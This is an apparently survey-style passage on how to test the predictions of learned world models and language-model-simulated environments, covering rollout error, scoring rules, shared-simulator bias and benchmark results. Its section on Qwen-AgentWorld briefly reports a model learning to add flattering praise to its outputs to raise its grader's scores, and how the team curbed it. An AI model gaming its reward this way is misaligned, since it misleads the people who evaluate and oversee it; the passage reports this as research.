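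In *SkyJEPA* (2026), Rao, Zhang and colleagues address the extreme case mentioned earlier, a nearly constant code. They trained a model to predict the flight of a four-rotor drone in compressed form, with a penalty that pushes the codes to spread out. They also trained a separate function to convert the finished codes into position, speed and orientation, so that they could measure errors in physical units. The penalty alone would not be enough, because codes can be well spread out and still omit the one detail that matters. Xu and colleagues train their compressed state to predict observations, rewards and the end of the episode, which further encourages it to retain useful information. But the average error over a whole image can be small even if the keyhole is missing, so the facts that matter to the task still need to be tested separately.

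### Surprise at impossible events

Psychologists study what infants expect by showing them physically impossible events and measuring, for example, whether they look longer. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) applies this method to V-JEPA, a network that predicts the codes of hidden parts of a video, such as its future frames. The network's "surprise" is the distance between the predicted code and the code of what actually appears.

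Researchers usually show the network two videos that differ only in one event. A ball rolls behind a screen, for instance, and either comes out or vanishes. The score for the pair is

S = E(impossible) − E(possible),

where E is the average prediction error. A positive score counts as correct, so guessing would be right half the time.

The average covers the whole picture, so the difference may come from somewhere other than the ball. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, also calculated a local score, using only the places and times at which the two videos visibly differ. They tested a V-JEPA model that was partway through training on videos from cameras worn by young children. Of 150 pairs, the model got 47 right by both scores, 24 by only the local score, 19 by only the overall score and 60 by neither. The scores disagreed on 28.7% of pairs, and each was right on fewer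 than half.

A model can look better or worse when it is scored only at the places where a violation occurs instead of over the whole picture. On videos that test whether objects move along continuous paths, another small model trained on children's videos scored about 80% overall but 54% at those places, so most of its apparent success must have come from elsewhere in the picture. A much larger model, trained on about two million videos, scored 68% overall and 73% at those places. On videos that test whether objects keep moving in the same direction, none of the four models reached 50% by either score.

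Scores below 50% are possible because ordinary motion is also hard to predict. In one pair, three of the models had larger errors for the possible video at the same place where the impossible video broke the rules. Xu and Cai suggest, but did not test, that the object's motion in the possible video caused the error. In *IntPhys 2* (2025), V-JEPA's surprise was no higher when a ball failed to reappear than when it reappeared. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) found that the surprise curves for possible and impossible videos were so similar that a little noise could determine which average was higher.

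Results are better for cruder violations. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports consistently higher surprise when objects jump to random places in three simulated control environments. A program that predicted no change would also have a large error at such a jump, so this result is weaker evidence than a correct response to a missing ball. Most of these tests also involve only observation, so they show little about whether a model can predict the effects of an agent's own actions.

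### From one step to twenty

In a one-step test, the predictor starts each prediction from the real history of what the environment returned, even if its previous prediction was wrong. In a rollout, only the starting point is real, because an agent has no observations of a future it is only considering.

Chen, Güttel and Mozaffari (2026), in *ROTE*, give the relation between the two. Let ε_j be the probability of an error at step j if every earlier step was right. The probability that all k steps are right is

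(1 − ε_1) × (1 − ε_2) × … × (1 − ε_k).

If every step has a 5% chance of error, regardless of earlier steps, the probability that a 20-step rollout has no errors is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

A measured accuracy of 95% per step doesn't determine what share of rollouts are perfect, because errors may not be independent. Suppose every game has 20 steps. If 5% of games contain an unfamiliar lock, and the predictor gets every step of those games wrong and every step of the others right, its accuracy is 95% per step and 95% of its rollouts are perfect. If instead the only change in each game is a key turning at one step, and the predictor misses only that step, its accuracy is still 95% per step, but none of its rollouts is perfect. A program that copies the current state would get the same result.

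Wang, Todd and colleagues did the same kind of calculation for GPT-4, raising its accuracy of 59.9% to the tenth power, and concluded that it would be right less than 1% of the time after ten steps. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that all ten steps change something, since the 59.9% is GPT-4's accuracy on such steps.

One prediction error can lead to others. If a predictor fails to predict that the key turns, it will then predict that the lid stays shut and the coin stays in the chest. In a one-step test, the game's message that the lock has turned would prevent those later mistakes. A later action can also remove an error. If the predictor wrongly predicts that the lamp is lit and the agent then switches it off, the predicted state is correct again.

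For states made of numbers, such as a drone's position, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how fast errors can grow. Suppose each step adds an error of at most ε, and the model can multiply an existing error by at most L. After H steps the error is at most

ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)).

Over 20 steps, this upper limit is about 57ε if L is 1.1, 20ε if L is 1 and 9ε if L is 0.9. Actual errors may partly cancel and so be smaller. A model of a ball settling in a bowl could have L below 1, because the ball ends up in the same place from different starting positions. When a ball is balanced on a ridge, small differences in its position grow, so even an excellent predictor will soon be wrong about it.

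In a rollout, the predictor also has to work from states unlike any in its training data. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) compares a video simulator trained with only real frames as context with one trained to handle imperfect frames. In five-minute rollouts, the simulator trained only on real frames had about ten times the image-quality error of the other.

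Wang, Gao and colleagues tested how errors spread by inserting a false fact, a weekly loss of $5,000, into the starting state of the company simulation. A model that fed each predicted state into the next step scored 8 to 14 points lower at every distance from one to ten steps. Another model, which predicted all the changes in one pass from the starting state, scored 1.7 points lower on average. An irrelevant false fact made almost no difference to either model. The researchers kept the final observation the same and moved the starting point back, so that longer predictions did not have harder targets.

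Another way to check a rollout is to replay its actions in the real environment. In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues let agents complete tasks inside the learned simulator, then ran the same actions in the real game. One agent, GPT-4o-mini, succeeded at every TextWorld task in the simulator, but its actions succeeded at only 69% in the real game. Replaying catches only the errors that ruin a plan, which is useful to anyone who wants to plan with the simulator, but it doesn't show where a prediction went wrong.

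Regular contact with the environment limits the damage from prediction errors. When the actions GPT-4o took in a simulated online shop were replayed in the real shop, its success rate was only 56% of its rate when it worked in the real shop from the start. Starting the simulated rollouts with real search results raised this ratio to nearly 100%. This also made the simulator's task easier, because it no longer had to predict the search results, which were the hardest part.

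## How can predictions be tested when the environment is random or generated as it runs?

If an action always has the same result, one mismatch shows that a prediction was wrong. In a random environment, a single outcome can refute only a forecast with probability 0 or 1. Suppose the text game draws a random number whenever a lid opens, so that a coin appears in 70% of chests. An agent that forecasts a coin with probability 0.7 is exactly right, even if the chest it opens is empty. Finding a coin would not prove the forecast right, because forecasts of 0.6 and 0.9 also make a coin the more likely result. To test forecasts between 0 and 1, a tester needs many outcomes and a score that rewards the right probability.

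### Scoring a probability

Counting correct guesses doesn't measure whether an agent's probabilities are accurate. If a chest contains a coin 70% of the time, an agent that gives the coin a probability of 0.7 and an agent that is certain of it will both guess "coin", and both will be right 70% of the time. But if opening the chest cost 0.9 coins, the certain agent would pay and lose 0.2 coins on average, while the other would leave it closed.

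The two most common scores for probability forecasts do distinguish these agents. Let f be the forecast probability of a coin, and let y be 1 if there is a coin and 0 if there isn't. The Brier score is (f − y)². The log score, written here as a loss and measured in nats, is −ln f if there is a coin and −ln(1 − f) if there isn't. Lower is better for both.

A forecast of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A forecast of 1.0 scores 0 for every chest with a coin and 1 for every empty one, which averages 0.30. The expected log loss for 0.7 is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.20 = 0.61 nats. For 1.0 it is infinite, because the loss for an empty chest is −ln 0.

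| Forecast of a coin | Top guess correct | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 70% | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 70% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 70% | 0.30 | Infinite |

Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probabilities. Some natural-looking scores, such as the plain distance between f and y, lack this property. If an event has a probability of 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 would have an average distance of 0.42 and a forecast of 1.0 would average 0.30, so an agent trained to minimize that distance would learn to overstate its confidence.

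The Brier score and log loss treat rare events very differently. Suppose a trap goes off once in a hundred openings. An agent that gives this a probability of zero has an expected Brier score of 0.0100, and an agent that gives the correct probability of 0.01 has an expected score of 0.0099. Under log loss, the first agent's score becomes infinite as soon as a trap goes off. Testers often avoid infinite scores by raising very small forecasts to some minimum, but the penalty then depends on the minimum they choose.

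An agent is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 0.7 happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it states. To check this, a tester groups the forecasts by stated probability and counts how often the event followed. Calibration is useful but easy to achieve. Suppose 60% of chests are oak and 90% of those hold a coin, while the rest are pine and 40% of those do, so 70% of all chests hold a coin. An agent that ignores the wood and always forecasts 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that forecasts 0.9 for oak and 0.4 for pine. The first has a Brier score of 0.21 and the second has 0.15, where lower is better. A tester should therefore report a proper score alongside calibration, and compare it with the score for always forecasting the overall frequency.

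### Separating randomness from error

Even a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.21 on the original chests. If p is the true probability, the expected score splits into two parts:

expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

If an event has probability p and the agent forecasts f, the expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term comes from the environment's randomness, which no forecaster can avoid, and the second is the agent's error. When p is 0.7 and f is 0.9, the terms are 0.21 and 0.04. The expected log loss splits in the same way, into the entropy of the true distribution and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the forecast. In this example, these are 0.61 and 0.15 nats.

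The amount of unavoidable randomness depends on what the agent can observe. The figure is 0.21 if the agent cannot see the wood and 0.15 if it can. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) points out a similar problem in software, where some values, such as a time stamp taken from the computer's clock, exist only once a command runs. A test that requires an exact match will count every such value as a prediction error.

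A tester can compare two agents' forecasts without knowing p. If both agents forecast the same events, p(1 − p) is the same for both and cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other. The comparison can still take a lot of data. Forecasts of 0.7 and 0.6 differ by only 0.01 in expected Brier score, and the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.09 per chest. The tester would need about 340 chests for the expected difference to be twice its standard error.

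### Sampling from a saved state

To measure an agent's error on a particular forecast, the tester needs the true probability. Many games and simulators can save their complete state, which lets the tester estimate that probability by repetition. The tester saves the game just before the lid opens, records whether a coin appears, then restores the saved state and opens the lid again. If 70 of 100 repetitions produce a coin, the estimate is 0.70 with a standard error of about 0.05. Halving the standard error takes four times as many repetitions.

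Each repetition needs fresh random numbers. Many programs save the state of their random-number generator with everything else, so restoring a save without reseeding the generator would give the same result 100 times. Even a perfect forecast will differ from the observed frequency because the number of repetitions is limited. For a true probability p and n repetitions, the average squared gap is p(1 − p)/n, which is 0.0021 in this case. The tester can estimate this amount and subtract it from the measured squared gap before attributing the rest to the agent.

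Restoring a saved state can also give a misleading test when it fixes facts the agent could not observe. Suppose the game fills its chests at the start, instead of when the lids open. The saved state then already contains a coin or lacks one, so all 100 repetitions agree. This does not refute the forecast of 0.7, because the agent had no way of knowing whether the coin was there. To test that kind of uncertainty, the tester has to start many new games, replay the agent's actions in each, and keep only the games that produced the same observations. The share of those games with a coin is the probability the agent should have given. The number of games needed grows quickly with the number of observations. If each observation had an even chance of coming out the same, only about one game in a thousand would still match after ten observations.

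When the possible results are sentences or images, hardly any two are identical, so the tester first has to sort them into groups that matter, such as "opens with a coin", "opens empty" and "stays shut".

Testers cannot restore a live website, a robot's surroundings or a conversation with a person to an exact earlier state, so they see only one outcome per prediction. By pooling many predictions, they can check calibration and compare agents, but they cannot tell whether a particular miss came from randomness or from an error in the agent's prediction. Repeating a situation approximately can help. For example, a robotics team can put a ball back in the same place and push it again, although small differences in placement will also affect the spread of results.

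### What counts as the truth when an AI model writes the environment

*OccuBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to simulate workplace software in 100 professional scenarios, such as emergency triage and hotel pricing. When an agent calls a tool, the simulating model writes the tool's reply. The prompt describes the starting state, but after that the state exists only in the text of the exchange, so some details are undecided until the model writes them.

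When a language model simulates the environment, a tester could compare the agent's prediction with the reply the model wrote, the probabilities of all the replies it might have written, or the rules in its prompt. The probabilities are the right standard for testing whether the agent can predict this environment, and they are easier to estimate than for most software. The saved state consists of the text so far, the simulating model and its settings, so the tester can submit the same text 100 times and count the replies. This can test a prediction about what will appear when a chest is opened, but a question about what is in the chest beforehand may have no answer to check.

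Comparing predictions with the specified rules can give a different result from comparing them with the simulator's replies. Hu and colleagues ran the same agent in the same scenarios with two models simulating the environment, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. In the triage scenario, the agent had to discharge a patient and move another into the vacated room. GPT-5.2 added two empty rooms that were not in the specification, and the agent used one of them and failed the task. If the agent had predicted that only the vacated room would be free, its prediction would have matched the specification but not GPT-5.2's reply.

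It isn't always clear that the simulator was at fault. In another scenario, the agent had to authorise the return of an item delivered in November 2023. GPT-5.2 refused because the return window had expired, and Hu and colleagues count this as an invented rule. But the simulated shop had already stated a 30-day return window, so the refusal was at least reasonable. In a third scenario, they fault GPT-5.2 for leaving a database specialist out of a staff list. Their record shows that the agent had asked for staff of tier 3 or above, and the specialist was tier 2. A prompt leaves many such questions open, and someone has to decide the right answers before scoring any predictions.

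Video systems store even less that a tester can inspect. Google DeepMind announced Genie 4, the newest in its Genie line, on October 27 (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*). It generates a scene with sound as the user moves through it. It can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, according to Gangwar (2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*), while the product page (Google DeepMind, *Genie 4*) gives a limit of around a minute of continuous interaction. According to the same page, visual details can drift and objects may not persist, especially in longer sessions, after several complex edits or when the user moves around.

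The state of such a world includes more than the latest frame. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind’s Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* reports that the previous version remembered up to a minute of what it had generated, so that users could return to places they had left. Gangwar describes how, for complex requests, Genie 4 works with a Gemini language model that splits the request into steps, monitors the scene and adjusts the steps as the scene changes. What happens next therefore depends partly on a plan that does not appear on the screen, so saving only the recent frames would not capture the whole state.

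### Free generation and explicit state

Language models make more mistakes tracking an environment when its state changes. Liu and colleagues gave seven models the complete state of a simulated software system, the code for one of its tools, and an agent's command. Each model had to predict the tool's reply and list any changes to the state, and the researchers checked both against the results of running the code. When nothing changed, the models got the state right at least 99% of the time. When something did change, they got it entirely right in only 10% to 23% of cases, and almost never when there were five or more changes.

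In cases with at least three changes, four of the models still wrote exactly the right reply 50% to 64% of the times they got the state wrong. A tester who compared only the replies would miss these errors until a later command depended on them. The models answered without extended reasoning, and the test counted unpredictable time stamps as errors, so these figures may underestimate current models. But the models also had the full state and the code, which a freely generated environment does not provide.

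Several designs from 2026 keep the environment's state outside the simulating model's text. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) describes each environment, a simulated iPhone, in a file that people can read. The file lists the apps and settings, their current values, and what each available action changes and returns. It also contains rules that the agent doesn't see. In one scenario, the agent has to let two people share a pair of earphones, and switching on mono audio pauses the podcast. A tester could ask the agent beforehand whether the podcast will keep playing and check its answer against the file. However, a language model still applies the rules, so the simulation may not do what the file specifies.

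*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Trace2Env, a system in which a program checks a language model's proposed changes to the state before saving them. The system first turns recordings of a real environment into a "worldbook" that lists its actions, the kinds of facts that can change, the apparent rules and examples of real replies. When an agent acts, the language model uses the worldbook and the stored state to propose a reply and a list of changes. Each change must update one declared variable, such as an object's location. The program applies the changes to a copy of the stored state, checks them against the declared variables, the rules and any constraints, and updates the stored state only if they pass. If the stored state has no entry for something, the system treats it as unknown, not as absent.

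*EvolveScaler* (2026) goes further and removes the language model from the running environment. The model writes a Python program from a specification, and the program then holds the state, enforces the rules and produces the text. Any question about the state therefore has an exact answer. The program can also replay a history with some events left out, so a tester could check predictions about what would have happened without those events.

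| Design | Where the state is | What determines the next state | What a tester can check against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | The text so far | A language model | Repeated replies |
| Scripted file | A list of values | A language model that follows written rules | Replies, values and rules |
| Checked changes | A stored record, with gaps | A language model's proposal, if a program accepts it | Replies and the record |
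| Generated program | The program's variables | The program | The exact state |

To find out whether explicit state makes an environment more faithful, Long and colleagues replayed an agent's simulated actions in the real game, as in the test described earlier. In ALFWorld, the agent succeeded at 93% of tasks in the real game. In a simulator that was just a prompted language model, it succeeded at 97%, but only 3% of tasks succeeded on replay. With Trace2Env, it succeeded at 88% in the simulator and 85% on replay. In SciWorld, a game of simple science experiments, replay success was 45% with the prompted model and 60% with Trace2Env.

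The worldbook may have contributed as much to the improvement as the checks did. In the paper's example of a failure, the agent types "put" to place a tissue box, but the real game requires "move". The prompted model accepted "put" and continued as if the box were in place. Many ALFWorld tasks end by placing an object, so this error could account for much of the 3% result, and an example of the right command might have prevented it. In tests of single replies, the stored state and checks alone raised the average score from 69.5 to 70.8 out of 100, the worldbook alone raised it to 74.4, and both together raised it to 75.9. But single replies don't test memory over many steps, where stored state should matter most.

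### Testing the environment before the agent

If the environment contradicts itself, a tester may blame the agent. Three checks can find most such contradictions before any agent is involved.

One test is to repeat an action from the same saved state. If the rules fix the result, every repetition should give the same one. If the specification says that 70% of chests hold a coin, about 70% of the repetitions should produce one, but a language model told to produce coins at that rate might produce them far more often. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter ran identical sequences of actions several times with each model they were considering as the simulator and compared the final states. They chose Claude Opus 4.5, which had the highest consistency, at 98.6%.

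Repeating runs from the same state also helps estimate how accurately any agent could predict the outcome. If two runs agree with probability c, the best possible accuracy for a top guess is between c and √c. For the coin, c is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so the limit is between 58% and 76%, and the true limit is 70%. An agent that scores 68% here has little left to gain, but the same score would be poor if every repetition agreed. Repetition can't reveal a mistake that the simulator makes every time, such as always accepting "put".

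The tester should also change something, leave it, and come back to see whether the change has lasted. In the text game, the tester could put a coin in a drawer, close it, do something else for five, twenty or a hundred steps, and reopen it. Long and colleagues give the example of deleting a file, which may produce no message but should cause an error when the agent later tries to read it. In a video environment, the tester can turn the camera away and back. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* describes a demonstration in which trees beside a gate were still in place after 20 and 40 seconds of camera movement. A single demonstration shows that the system can do this, but a test would measure how often it does so after each delay. If objects start to disappear after 40 seconds, prediction tests should stay within that time or report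 later steps separately.

The remaining check is to do two independent actions in both orders and compare the results. Lighting the lamp and then locking the chest should leave the same state as doing them in reverse. In a random environment, the two orders should give the same frequencies of results over many runs. A freely generated environment can fail this check because the order changes the text that the model continues from. The check doesn't apply to dependent actions, such as turning the key and opening the lid.

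### When the agent and the environment share a model

Suppose the same language model writes the game's replies and powers the agent. The agent opens a chest whose contents have not been decided. If the model tends to put rusty keys in chests, the game is likely to produce a rusty key, and the agent is likely to predict one. The agent scores well without having learned anything from the game. Its prediction is accurate for this environment, but its score would fall if a different model wrote the replies.

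To detect whether an agent benefits from sharing habits with the model that simulates its environment, researchers can test at least two agents in environments run by each of their models. If agent A beats agent B by more in the environment run by A's model than in the one run by B's, shared habits may be the cause. OccuBench includes such a comparison, although it measures task success, not predictions. Hu and colleagues tested eight agents with each of three simulating models.

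| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash as simulator | Qwen 3.5 Plus as simulator | GPT-5.2 as simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6% | 74.3% | 42.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.9% | 61.8% | 28.3% |
| Average of all eight | 67.9% | 63.4% | 29.3% |

GPT-5.2 beat Qwen by 14.1 percentage points in GPT-5.2's environment and by 12.5 in Qwen's. The difference of 1.6 points is too small to mean much with 382 tasks. Qwen dropped from fourth place to sixth when it ran the environment. GPT-5.2 kept a larger share of its usual score in its own environment than any other agent did, which could be a sign of shared habits, but it was also the best agent in all three environments. The low scores in that column have another cause, because the researchers used only Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator when they checked that the tasks were solvable.

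*EIBench* (2026) found a clearer effect in conversations that test how well a model handles a person's emotions. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each simulated the person, and each gave its own model a higher score than the other simulator did. Without the self-scored models, the two simulators ranked the models very similarly (rank correlation 0.93, where 1 means the same order). Here the simulators also gave the scores, so the effect could reflect a preference for familiar answers as well as an advantage in the conversation itself.

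Sirdeshmukh and Wetter used Claude Opus 4.5 both to run their environments and as one of the agents, and argue that this gave it no advantage. The file specifies the result of every action, and the simulating model has no access to the grading criteria. As an agent, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.5% of scenarios, behind GPT-5.2-pro with 48.3% and GPT-5 with 44.9%. The argument is convincing for results that the file fully determines. They also cite the 98.6% consistency, but this is weaker support, because a simulator with strong tendencies of its own would also be consistent. They did not report agents' scores with a different simulator, which would have settled whether Claude Opus 4.5 had an advantage.

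If only one model is available to simulate the environment, a tester can separate predictions about facts the history determines from predictions about facts it leaves open. An agent must track the game to predict that a coin is still in the drawer, but not to predict what an untouched chest will contain. If an agent beats agents built on other models only on the open facts, the likely explanation is that its model and the simulating model tend to generate similar details.

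The risk is growing for video environments. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent built around a Gemini model and tested in worlds made by Genie 3. The agent could orient itself and follow instructions there. It also trained in such worlds, where Gemini set the tasks and estimated the rewards. Google DeepMind gives no success rates for these worlds and did not score the agent's predictions. Genie 3 did at least respond only to the agent's actions and had no information about its goals. Genie 4, however, builds on Gemini models, so a Gemini-based agent would share a model family with its environment.

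The connection is even more direct in an early robotics experiment, where Gemini 4 Argon writes a step-by-step plan for a robot and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the video. A caption such as "the robot picks up the cup" makes the video more likely to show that happening. A video in which the plan succeeds is therefore poor evidence that the plan would work with a real robot, or that a prediction based on it would be correct.

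### The generated world and the real one

An agent can predict a generated environment perfectly and still be wrong about what that environment imitates. In the prompted version of ALFWorld, the "put" command put the object in place, but in the real game it did nothing. Likewise, if a video system tends to lose objects that have been out of view for a minute, the best predictor of that system will predict that they vanish, which would be the wrong prediction for a robot in a real home.

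Simulated people also differ from real ones. Many tests of customer-service agents use a language model as the customer, which makes the customer part of the agent's environment. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people, using the same agent and the same 165 tasks. The simulated users behaved more alike and were more cooperative. They gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong. An agent that learned to predict them would expect real customers to be more forthcoming and calmer than they are.

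Changing the simulating model alters these habits but may not remove them. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept the agent fixed and found that changing only the simulated user moved the agent's average score by 15.2 points across 375 tasks. The simulated users' most common fault was giving information before the agent had asked for it. According to *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), earlier studies found that language models tend to revert to acting as a helpful assistant when they play a user. Models from different companies can share this habit, so agreement between two simulators does not show that either resembles a person.

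If an agent will only ever play a generated game, the tester can test its predictions in that game alone. Otherwise, the tester also needs some recorded results from the real environment, even if only a few hundred. The tester can then give the agent the same histories and actions in both environments and compare its prediction scores. If the agent scores much better in the generated environment, and the real one is no more random, then some of what it has learned applies only to the simulator.

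## How well do language-model agents predict what happens next?

When an agent turns on a tap, its command changes the tap, and any cup in the sink then fills according to the environment's rules. In a 2024 test, Wang, Todd and colleagues scored GPT-4's predictions of these two kinds of change separately. They gave GPT-4 the complete state of a text game and the agent's action, usually with a description of the rules.

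When an action changed something, GPT-4 predicted the action's direct effects correctly up to 77.1% of the time. When the environment then changed something by itself, GPT-4's best accuracy was 49.7%. If it had to predict everything in one step, it often left out the environment's changes, including some it predicted correctly when asked about them alone. It handled most on/off facts well, and its errors were mainly in facts that needed arithmetic, such as a temperature, or common sense, such as a camera's aperture setting.

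GPT-4 also depended heavily on the written rules. Without them, its best accuracy in predicting the environment's own changes fell to 24.4%. An agent in an unfamiliar game usually has no written rules to read.

Four of the researchers tried the task themselves and averaged 80% on a sample where GPT-4 got 49%. Their score shows that most of the predictions were possible. The gap doesn't measure the usual difference between people and GPT-4, because the researchers took the sample from the five games where GPT-4 did worst and balanced it between GPT-4's correct and incorrect predictions.

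Researchers have since tested stronger models and trained some specifically to predict. But the 2026 software test by Liu and colleagues showed that newer models still have trouble predicting changes when they are prompted without such training.

### Training on particular environments

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with training in five text environments: ALFWorld, SciWorld, TextWorld (which generates short adventure games), WebShop (an online shop) and StableToolBench (which imitates software tools).

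The researchers had GPT-4o play the three games and use the shop, collecting 40,000 recordings for each game and 70,000 for the shop. For the tools, they used 160,000 existing examples of single calls. They then trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the environment's next reply from the history and the action. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the reply exactly and correctly stated whether the task was complete.

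| Environment | Best prompted model, no examples | Best prompted model, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 58.8% | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

Some of the improvement probably came from learning each environment's wording. GPT-5 rose from 13.1% to 49.4% in SciWorld after seeing three examples, from which it could learn little about the game's rules but could see how the game phrases its replies. In one TextWorld run, the game described a door as "it is what it is, a wooden door", while the trained model predicted that the door "looks well-built". Exact-match scoring counts this as an error, although neither description would help an agent get through the door.

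The near-perfect scores in ALFWorld and SciWorld also depended on information that an agent would not have. Li and colleagues gave the predicting model a description of the initial state, including hidden facts such as the contents of each closed cabinet and drawer in ALFWorld. If the agent opened cabinet 3, the model could look up what was inside. The 99.9% score therefore shows that a small model can learn ALFWorld's rules and wording almost completely, but not that an agent could predict what it will find.

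Learning an environment's rules doesn't give a model facts from outside it. In one example, an agent asked a banking tool for the codes that identify Japanese banks in international transfers. The trained model returned a properly formatted list of invented banks with codes such as "01234567".

Accuracy levelled off at about 20,000 training recordings in the three games and about 70,000 in the shop, but it was still rising at 160,000 examples for the software tools. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned most of what there was to learn in the games, while accuracy for the shop and the tools kept improving with model size up to 7 billion parameters, the largest tested.

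### From single replies to whole tasks

Li and colleagues also ran their replay test, described earlier, with seven agents. They divided each agent's success rate on replay by its usual success rate in the real environment. With the Qwen simulator, this ratio averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop, where search results are hard to predict.

These ratios measure how often the simulated tasks worked in reality, not how many steps passed before a prediction went wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at 46% of SciWorld tasks in the simulator, but the same actions succeeded at 58% when replayed in the real environment, so the simulator must have counted some successful runs as failures. A ratio can also be based on very few successes. GPT-4o-mini's ratio in ALFWorld was 1.00, but the model succeeded at only 7.7% of the tasks, or about 15.

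GPT-4o-mini did worse in other environments, with ratios of 0.70 in SciWorld and 0.16 in WebShop. The simulators had learned from recordings of GPT-4o, and Li and colleagues attribute the lower ratios to GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent, taking actions that GPT-4o would rarely take. Schmidhuber warned in 1990 of a similar gap in a model's training data.

To test the explanation, the researchers trained one SciWorld simulator on 4,000 recordings of GPT-4o and another on 1,000 recordings from each of four agents. For four other agents, whose behaviour was in neither set, the average ratio was 0.83 with the first simulator and 0.91 with the second. The explanation is plausible, but this experiment supports it only weakly, because GPT-4o-mini accounts for the whole increase. Its ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81, which means roughly 20 successful tasks instead of 12. GPT-4-turbo's ratio rose by 0.10, Gemini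 2.5 Flash's fell by the same amount, and GPT-4.1's did not change.

Unfamiliar rooms were less of a problem for the simulator than unfamiliar behaviour. The average ratio was 0.94 in ALFWorld homes with new layouts and 0.96 in a set that included new types of room. The simulator received a description of each new home, so it only had to apply the same rules to different contents.

For long tasks, it also matters whether a model predicts the whole next state or only what changes. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text world models, describes whole-state prediction as suited to games and code, where the environment's replies are short. A web page can run to thousands of tokens (the word fragments language models process), and a click may alter only a few elements, so many web systems predict only the change. The survey cites one study in which short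 descriptions of changes worked about as well as full pages for choosing the next action, but their performance fell fastest as plans became longer.

### One simulator for seven kinds of environment

Alibaba's Qwen team trained one model to predict replies from software tools, web search, a command-line terminal, programming tools, Android apps, websites and desktop computers. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes two versions, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, and more than 10 million recordings of interaction with real environments. For apps, websites and desktops, the model reads and writes text descriptions of the screen, not images.

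Training had three stages. In the first, the model learned to continue the recordings and specialist texts on subjects such as law and medicine. The team gave little weight to replies that mostly repeated the agent's command, since these contain almost no information about the environment. In the second stage, the model learned from 7,094 examples to reason in writing before predicting a reply. The third stage was reinforcement learning, which drew on a pool of about 92,000 examples. Another language model provided 90% of the reward by grading the predictions, and programs that checked specific facts provided the other 10%.

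The team had to prevent the model from taking two shortcuts. They removed recordings in which a tap or click had no visible effect, often because the device was slow, since these would have taught the model to copy the current screen. During reinforcement learning, the model also began adding praise to its predictions, such as saying that an operation had filled in all the fields correctly, because this raised its grades. The program checks and stricter grading instructions reduced the benefit of adding praise.

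To compare models, the team built AgentWorldBench from recordings of five agents working on nine existing sets of tasks. It contains 2,170 predictions. A judge, GPT-5.2, compares each predicted reply with the actual one and grades it for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. A predicted calculation result must match exactly, but the predicted contents of a file the agent has never seen only need to be plausible. The score is the average grade on a scale of 100, not the percentage of predictions that were correct.

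| Environment | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen-AgentWorld-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tools | 70.1 | 54.9 | 57.9 | 64.8 |
| Web search | 37.3 | 35.1 | 26.0 | 36.7 |
| Terminal | 53.7 | 59.2 | 46.1 | 54.0 |
| Programming tools | 66.3 | 64.1 | 47.6 | 65.6 |
| Android apps | 60.0 | 61.5 | 53.2 | 58.2 |
| Websites | 51.8 | 54.7 | 47.1 | 49.6 |
| Desktop computers | 68.6 | 66.6 | 56.3 | 65.9 |
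| Average | 58.3 | 56.6 | 47.7 | 56.4 |

The last two columns compare a model before and after training as a simulator. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model had the highest average, 58.7, less than half a point above GPT-5.4. All the models date from June 2026 or earlier. Newer models did not always do better. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 15 points below the older Claude Opus 4.6 on software tools.

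The comparison favours the trained models because their reward during reinforcement learning used the same five criteria as the benchmark. A separate set of tests, scored mainly by programs, is fairer. GPT-5.4 led these tests with 72.9%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 70.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 67.6% and the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model with 67.1%. (The paper's text puts the Qwen model second, but its table puts it fourth.) Training still raised the smaller model's score from 48.2% to 57.3% and the larger one's from 60.0% to 67.1%.

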